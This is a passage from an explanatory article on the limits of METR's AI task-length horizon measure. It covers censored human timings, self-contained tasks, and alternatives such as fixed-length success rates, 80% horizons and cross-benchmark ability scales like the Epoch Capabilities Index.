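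How long people take is also hard to measure, because most of METR's longer tasks lack timed human attempts. A failed human attempt is a censored result. If someone gives up after 20 hours, the task may take them more than 20 hours. METR left failed attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and notes that treating those attempts as censored would increase the measured task lengths. That would also lengthen the horizons.

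Very long tasks can also change what the horizon means. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who receives regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job alone. METR's current suite has no tasks that involve repeated interaction with a person, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

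The first results on new long tasks would test both the trend and whether difficulty keeps rising with the time humans need, as it did for tasks of up to 30 hours.

### Other measures and linked benchmarks

Forecasters can avoid some of the problem by predicting success rates at fixed task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian plot each system's estimated chance of success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. A forecast of the success rate on four-hour tasks stays within the range of the suite even when the 50% horizon goes beyond it. Such a forecast can still fail eventually, because the success rate on four-hour tasks will also approach 100%.

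The 80% horizon also stays within the suite's range of task lengths for longer than the 50% horizon does. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour when its 50% horizon was 12 hours. But METR reads both off the same curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent test. Measuring horizons at much higher success rates requires far more data. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

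Forecasters can also predict ability directly, without converting it into hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability estimates, after rescaling, almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons ($R^2 = 0.996$). This approach avoids guessing how human time relates to difficulty beyond 30 hours. The benchmark's limit still applies, because a system that solves every task could have any sufficiently high ability.

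A harder benchmark can supply the missing upper limit on a system's ability if enough systems have been tested on both it and the old one to put the two benchmarks on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way, though its scale is harder to interpret than one in hours. Suppose two systems solve everything on an old benchmark, but one scores 30% and the other 70% on a harder one. The combined scale can separate them, and a forecaster can test an ability trend against both systems' scores.

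Converting those abilities back into horizons would still require extrapolation. Donahue's regression had an $R^2$ of 0.977 for 14 recent systems with measured horizons, but that figure describes the fit below the limit. There are no reliable horizons above the limit to check the conversion against. A forecaster who wants a testable prediction should register the score on the harder benchmark, which evaluators can measure, and give the horizon only as an interpretation.
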